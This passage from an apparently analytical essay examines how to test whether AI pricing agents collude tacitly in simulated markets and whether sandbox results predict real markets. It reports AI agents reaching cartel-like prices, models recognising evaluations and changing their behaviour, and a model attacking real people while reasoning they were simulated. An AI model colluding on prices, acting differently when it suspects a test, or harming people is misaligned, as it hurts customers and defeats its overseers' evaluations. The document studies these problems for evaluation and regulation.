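For the result of two collusive sessions in eight, the lower limit is the true rate at which two or more would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. When the count is zero, the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of sessions. Tran and Yu's eight sessions therefore do not establish whether GPT-5.2 reaches cartel-like prices rarely or most of the time. To bring the upper limit below 5 per cent, a researcher would need 72 sessions with no collusion.

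Comparing two models takes even more sessions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 23 sessions per model if the true rates are 30 and 70 per cent, and about 58 if they are 25 and 50 per cent.

For average scores, the number of sessions needed depends on how much sessions vary. Detecting a difference of 0.2 on the profit index would take roughly 15 sessions per condition if they varied as little as Lee's Claude markets, 70 if they varied like the DeepSeek markets, and 170 if they varied like the GPT markets. These figures are rough because the outcomes cluster, but they differ enough that researchers should run a pilot before choosing a sample size.

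Session order matters when a company serves the model over the internet. Lee collected 20 sessions of each market in two batches on consecutive days. In the markets shared by Gemini and GPT, the average profit index was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. With 11 kinds of market to compare, one gap like this could easily be chance, but a provider might also have changed a model overnight. Alternating between conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the next, would keep such a change from looking like a difference between conditions.

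### Fixing the threshold in advance

The share of sessions counted as "collusive" depends on the threshold the researcher sets. Lee called a market near-monopoly if its profit index was at least 0.6, and partly collusive if it was between 0.15 and 0.6. Of the DeepSeek markets, 25 per cent were near-monopoly, and 50 per cent fell into one of the two categories. Either threshold is defensible, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can pick the more striking figure, perhaps without noticing.

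Researchers should register their plan publicly before collecting data. The plan should specify the threshold, the scoring window, the number of sessions, the model versions, the prompts, and how the analysis will treat markets that never settle. It should also name the main comparison, so that readers can tell it apart from patterns the researchers noticed later. Registration matters even more with AI agents than with people, because it is easy to rerun a simulation until it produces an interesting result.

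Werner registered the hypotheses and tests in advance, including the hypothesis that prices would rise with the share of firms using a program. In the three-firm markets, the first program seemed to lower prices instead. Because the prediction was on record, readers can see that it failed.

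## From the simulated market to real ones

A simulated market is useful to a regulator only if agents that collude in it also tend to raise prices for real customers. Economists had the same problem with experiments on students and have some evidence on how well those results carry over.

### Laboratory markets and real cartels

Engel warns that experiments are not meant to copy reality. Experimenters assign people to conditions at random, so they know what caused any difference in the results. But the laboratory market is far simpler than any that an authority has to judge. He recommends checking laboratory results against field experiments and data from ordinary markets, which have different weaknesses.

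Engel tries this on a famous merger case. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the British holiday company Airtours from buying its rival First Choice, which would have left three large sellers of short-haul package holidays instead of four. The Commission feared tacit collusion, but it lost in court in 2002. None of the 657 treatments in Engel's survey matches that market, where holidays differed, demand fluctuated and sellers fixed their capacity a year and a half ahead. To predict the level of collusion, he would need to know how seven such features interact, which would take far more data. He therefore estimates only the difference that the number of sellers makes. Other things equal, experimental markets with fewer than four sellers score about 20 points higher on his scale. He takes this as support for the Commission, though the prediction can't be checked because the merger never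 went ahead.

The people in the experiments also differ from those who set real prices. In Engel's data, managers collude about 21 points more than other participants, though that estimate is not significant after clustering, and sellers who decide as a group collude about 21 points less. A real pricing department is a group of managers, so the student results could either overstate or understate how much it would collude.

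Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, compared the laboratory results with two kinds of real case. Tacit collusion is generally legal and so leaves few case files, but the European Commission has to predict it when reviewing mergers. In more than 2,400 merger reports published between 1990 and 2004, they found 25 mergers where the Commission had seriously considered tacit collusion and intervened in at least one market. These mergers covered 222 markets, and the Commission expected tacit collusion in 29. In nearly all of those 29, two firms of similar size would have held most of the market. A model using only the two largest firms' combined share and the ratio between their shares correctly predicted 79 per cent of the Commission's decisions.

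Experiments have produced similar results. In one by Fonseca and Normann that varied firms' capacities, prices were highest with two equal firms and lowest with three unequal ones. But the 41 cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006 had a median of five members, and the members were often very unequal in size. Only five of the 41 had a structure for which the merger model would have predicted tacit collusion.

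Both sets of findings may be right, because cartel members communicate. In Fonseca and Normann's chat experiment, groups of four hardly colluded until they could exchange messages. Selection could also widen the gap, because two equal firms that can keep prices high without communicating don't need illegal meetings, so they rarely appear in cartel files.

The agreement between experiments and merger decisions is weaker support than it looks, though, because the decisions record what officials expected, not what firms later did. Those expectations can also change quickly. In comparable mergers from 2004 to 2007, the Commission cited possible tacit collusion in only two of 274 markets. The officials and experimenters had also learned much the same economic theory, which may partly explain why they agreed.

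The cartel evidence is a reason to match an AI test's communication channel to the real market before matching the number of firms. A test with six agents that can't communicate is weak evidence about how six agents that can email one another would behave.

### Pricing software in real markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer which stations used pricing software, because stations don't announce it. Two of the same economists describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of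 these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software became widely available in Germany.

Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To reduce this problem, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters helped to pay for the software. Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent. (The margin is a small part of the pump price, so drivers saw a much smaller percentage increase.)

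This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only forecast demand better, monopoly stations should have gained too, and a station's gain should not have depended on its rival's software. The stations' reactions also suggest that they punished price cuts. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A firm that cared only about current profit would normally follow both cuts and rises.

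It is still a less direct test than forcing a price cut in a copied market. If a brand changed its pricing policy when it bought the software, the method would wrongly attribute both effects to the software. Brown and MacKay suggest that the pattern may reflect collusion, or just both firms' commitment to automatic reactions. No one outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program, so Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software. If the stations did share a program, its vendor could have been coordinating them.

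Werner's laboratory markets offer a rough comparison. With two sellers, prices rose sharply only when programs set both prices, much as in German duopolies. With three sellers, the results differed: two programs were enough to raise prices in the laboratory, while German margins rose only when all three stations adopted pricing programs. One match and one mismatch don't validate a test, but more comparisons like this would take little effort.

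Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that when Amazon sellers began to use repricing software, they cut their prices by 17 per cent and market prices fell by 10 per cent. Most of these tools undercut the cheapest rival. Vendors then developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent after a seller adopted such a rule. Musolff's model suggests that when prices cycle between resets and undercutting, their average equals the monopoly price, although such cycles were still rare in the data.

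The rise is tacit coordination in a loose sense, but people designed it; the programs did not discover it by trial and error. It doesn't require punishment, since a rival that always undercuts by a cent will raise its price when the leader does, out of self-interest. A sandbox should include both kinds of rule among its scripted rivals, because a language model may meet them as soon as it enters a real market. It should also score the agent over several complete cycles, or the score will depend on where in a cycle the session ended.

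Prices can also rise because one firm can change its prices faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily one charged about 10 per cent more for the same products and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more.

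Suppose one firm in the two-firm logit market must fix its price for a week while the other can respond at once. The slow firm knows its rival will undercut it a little whatever it does, and that the rival will charge more if the slow firm does. The slow firm's best price is about 1.64, and the fast firm's most profitable reply is about 1.55. The slow firm earns 0.24 and the fast firm 0.30, compared with 0.22 each at the Nash price of 1.47. The profit index is about 0.38, although neither firm threatens the other and each would behave the same way if the market ran for only one week.

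For the five retailers, Brown and MacKay estimate that such differences raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent. These figures depend on their model of demand and on the assumption that the retailers didn't collude, so they can't show whether the retailers did. They do show that the usual sandbox, where all agents set prices at the same moment, leaves out a cause of high prices in real markets. A designer can add it by letting one agent set its price less often than the others.

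*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole American economy but provides the least evidence about collusion. It counts a job advertisement as AI pricing if it asks for AI skills and contains the word "pricing". The share of such jobs among all pricing jobs rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, from a very low base, and peaked at 1.5 per cent in 2021. Sales, employment and markups grew faster at firms that posted these jobs. Larger and more productive firms were also more likely to post them, so the software may not have caused the growth. Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a single monopolist that learns what its customers will pay, so higher markups need not involve rivals.

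The measure is also crude. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) rank the consultancy Deloitte first and the bank JPMorgan Chase seventh by number of AI pricing job advertisements. Deloitte's recruits presumably advise other firms, and a bank may use "pricing" to mean valuing securities. They could check the method only against the few firms that publish their AI pricing plans, such as Uber.

None of these studies identifies a firm that uses a language model to set its prices. They show that automated pricing can raise prices in practice, by at least three routes, but they can't confirm any current model's sandbox score.

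### How a deployment differs from the sandbox

The language model is one part of the pricing system a firm buys. Bichler and colleagues describe designs from AI vendors in which an agent connects to the shop's catalogue, stock, pricing and advertising systems and prepares price changes for a person to approve. A typical test agent, by contrast, has a table of past prices and a few lines of notes.

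What an agent sees affects its reasoning as well as its prices. When Bichler and colleagues' agents saw the full history and rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of their written plans discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they saw summaries without rival prices. An audit of only the model and its prompt would miss this, so Bichler and colleagues argue that audits should cover the other deployment choices too. The simplest way to do this is to connect the firm's actual configuration, including its real data feed and tools, to a simulated market.

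Human approval slows an agent's reactions, which makes undercutting more attractive to its rivals. If a rival can undercut for $k$ periods before anyone responds, the condition for a grim trigger becomes

$$\delta^k \ge \delta^*.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, firms in the two-firm logit market can sustain the monopoly price even if they take up to 18 periods to respond to a rival's price cut. With four firms, the limit is 11 periods. If a period is a few hours long, the delay from having a manager approve prices once a day would therefore not make collusion unprofitable. The manager could still change the outcome by rejecting some of the agent's proposals, for example by approving price rises more readily than cuts. A study should record both the proposed and approved prices. It should also include a condition without approval, because, according to Clark and Ershov, vendors of pricing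 software report that most customers let it run unattended.

Competing sellers may also buy their AI agents from different vendors, and in Lee's experiment mixing models could raise or lower the profit index. Even a test with the right mix can quickly go out of date when a vendor releases a new model. Claude Opus 5's successor, for example, refused to join cartels in the Vending-Bench Arena.

Most sandboxes also keep the same firms throughout, whereas high prices in a real market attract new ones. Suppose that two firms in the logit market both charge the monopoly price and a third enters with an equally good product. If the incumbents don't react, the entrant's most profitable price is about 1.59. It then earns 0.34 per period, as much as each incumbent earned before, while each incumbent's profit falls to 0.14. If all three then move to the Nash price, the entrant still earns 0.12, so only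 a substantial cost of entry would keep it out. In merger reviews, the Commission treats barriers to entry as close to a precondition for tacit collusion, and leaving entry out of a sandbox amounts to assuming that the barriers are absolute. Designers could let a new agent enter halfway through for a fixed fee, and check whether the incumbents fight it, accommodate it or draw it into charging the higher price.

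In real markets, customers may soon be AI agents too. Most tests simulate customers with a formula, but Engel's survey found less collusion when people played the buyers. Language-model buyers can also resist high prices, as they did in Agrawal and colleagues' metals auction.

Buying agents that only compare prices could lower prices in competitive markets but give sellers more reason to collude. In the two-firm logit market, better comparison means a smaller $\mu$, which pushes the Nash price down towards cost but the monopoly price up towards 2. Collusion becomes far more valuable, while the discount factor needed to sustain it rises only from 0.39 to 0.50. Buyers that haggle, wait or reveal one seller's offer to another might have quite different effects, which a demand formula can't show.

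### When an agent recognises the test

These gaps would remain even if the agent behaved the same way in simulated and real markets. A separate problem arises if it notices that the market is artificial and changes its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases.

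A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses figures from Anthropic's own audits of the released model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how behaviour changed, or in which direction.

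In a pricing test, the bias could make agents look either less or more collusive than they would be in a real market. An agent that suspects an antitrust audit may price competitively until the audit ends. One that thinks it is playing a business game may treat a cartel as good play, because no real customer pays. The figures for Mythos come from other kinds of test, so they don't show which reaction is more common among pricing agents. The standard logit market is widely used, so agents may recognise it easily.

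Models can also mistake reality for a test. During one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

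The same rule makes sense for markets. Collusion in a simulated market should count even if the agent calls the market a game in its notes, because it might think a real shop is a game too. Competitive prices should count for less if the agent suspects a test.

A researcher can partly measure how suspecting a simulation affects an agent's prices by running identical markets in which the prompt describes the setting as a simulation, describes it as a live business, or doesn't say. Different prices would show that the agent is sensitive to the description, but similar prices could mean that it didn't believe the description. A stronger check uses records from a firm's deployment. The researcher recreates past pricing decisions, with the original history and tool outputs, and asks the agent to set each price again. The new prices should match the original ones. The researcher then presents the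 same numbers in the sandbox's format. If the prices consistently differ, the sandbox changes the agent's behaviour, although the cause could be the layout as well as suspicion.

### Testing the prediction itself

The most direct test of whether a sandbox predicts behavior in real markets is to rank several models in it and check whether they rank the same way in the field. The researcher should publish the sandbox ranking before collecting any field data. The field score can be the difference in margins between similar local markets that use different agents. It can't be a profit index, because that requires the Nash price, which nobody knows in a real market.

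A shadow market is the safest place to start. Each agent receives a firm's live data and proposes prices, but the firm keeps setting its own. This shows whether an agent can handle real data and how it would respond to rivals' actual price cuts. It can't show whether high prices would last, because the firms don't charge the proposed prices, so rivals can't react to them.

To test that, agents must set real prices. A retail chain could assign models at random to its own shops, but this would usually put only one agent in each local market, which was not enough to raise margins in the German petrol data. The most informative condition therefore requires competing firms to take part, but firms that plan pricing experiments together could break competition law. An online marketplace could run the experiment among consenting sellers, or a regulator could supervise it, with a limit on prices and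 a rule for stopping early. Customers would still pay higher prices if the agents colluded. A researcher could instead wait for firms to adopt agents on their own and compare markets before and after, as Assad and colleagues did, but would then have to account for differences between firms that adopt agents and firms that don't.

The number of models limits what such a study can prove. With four models, a sandbox with no predictive value would still rank them in the right order by chance one time in 24. With five, the chance of getting the order right or swapping only one adjacent pair is about the same. A convincing study would need eight or ten models, or several configurations of each.

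Noise also weakens the observed relationship. If $r$ is the true correlation between sandbox and field, and $R_s$ and $R_f$ are the reliabilities of the two scores (the share of their variation that reflects real differences between models), a study can expect to observe

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r\sqrt{R_s R_f}.$$

If measurements have a reliability of 0.8 in the sandbox and 0.5 in the field, even a perfect relationship between the two would produce an observed correlation of only 0.63. A weak result from a few noisy local markets would therefore not prove that the sandbox had failed.

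Rankings also leave out the size of the effect, so a sandbox could rank ten models correctly and still greatly overstate how much customers would pay. The sandbox should also predict how prices depend on adoption, by running each model against a rival that uses an agent and against one that doesn't. The petrol study provides a pattern it should try to reproduce.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

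Some researchers would require sandbox tests now. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that regulators should assume by default that AI agents with chain-of-thought reasoning, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, will collude tacitly. Before using these agents for market decisions, firms would have to show in simulations that the agents' behaviour does not undermine competition. The argument rests partly on experiments in which it took considerable effort to modify DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so that it would not collude. The paper concedes that certification may look politically unviable in many countries, but says support for it is growing.

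The strongest argument for testing in simulated markets is that the alternatives are poor. Clark and Ershov mention a proposal to look for collusive rules in a program's code. This could work for an Amazon repricer that resets its price at a stated minimum, but not for a language model, which has no such line of code. They also suggest that authorities test suspect algorithms in simulated scenarios before the algorithms are used, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high.

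The default assumption is harder to defend. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents and Bichler and colleagues' agents dropped from high prices to at or near the Nash level when the researchers changed the agents' instructions or the information they saw. These results support testing each configuration more than they support a presumption against a whole class of models.

Whether certification would do more good than harm depends on how common collusion is. Suppose a test fails 80 per cent of the deployments that would raise prices and 20 per cent of those that wouldn't. If 10 out of 100 deployments would raise prices, the test correctly fails 8 and wrongly fails 18. If 60 would, it correctly fails 48 and wrongly fails 8. These error rates are invented, because nobody can know the real ones until someone compares sandbox results with real markets.

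Whether an agent is certified would also depend on the rivals it faces in the test. In Lee's markets, the price leader earned less than its followers, so a test based on profit would flag the followers, while one based on who raises prices would flag the leader. Vendors could train their agents to pass a test whose design they know, and an agent that recognises the test could pass without being safe. Regulators could keep some test markets secret and change them often, but firms would then find it harder to challenge a failure. Frequent model updates would require frequent retesting, which a large retailer could afford more easily than a corner shop.

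Another objection is that certification would hold software to a stricter legal standard than people, who can usually collude tacitly without breaking the law. A defender could reply that software makes tacit collusion easier to copy and is easier to test in advance. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested a narrower rule that might be enough if evidence of harm grew. Under this rule, once an authority had found illegal conduct, the firm would have to prove that its algorithm had not contributed. The commission also suggested considering liability for outside suppliers of such software. Neither proposal would require a licence before use, but the first would rarely reach tacit collusion because it would apply only after an authority had found an infringement.
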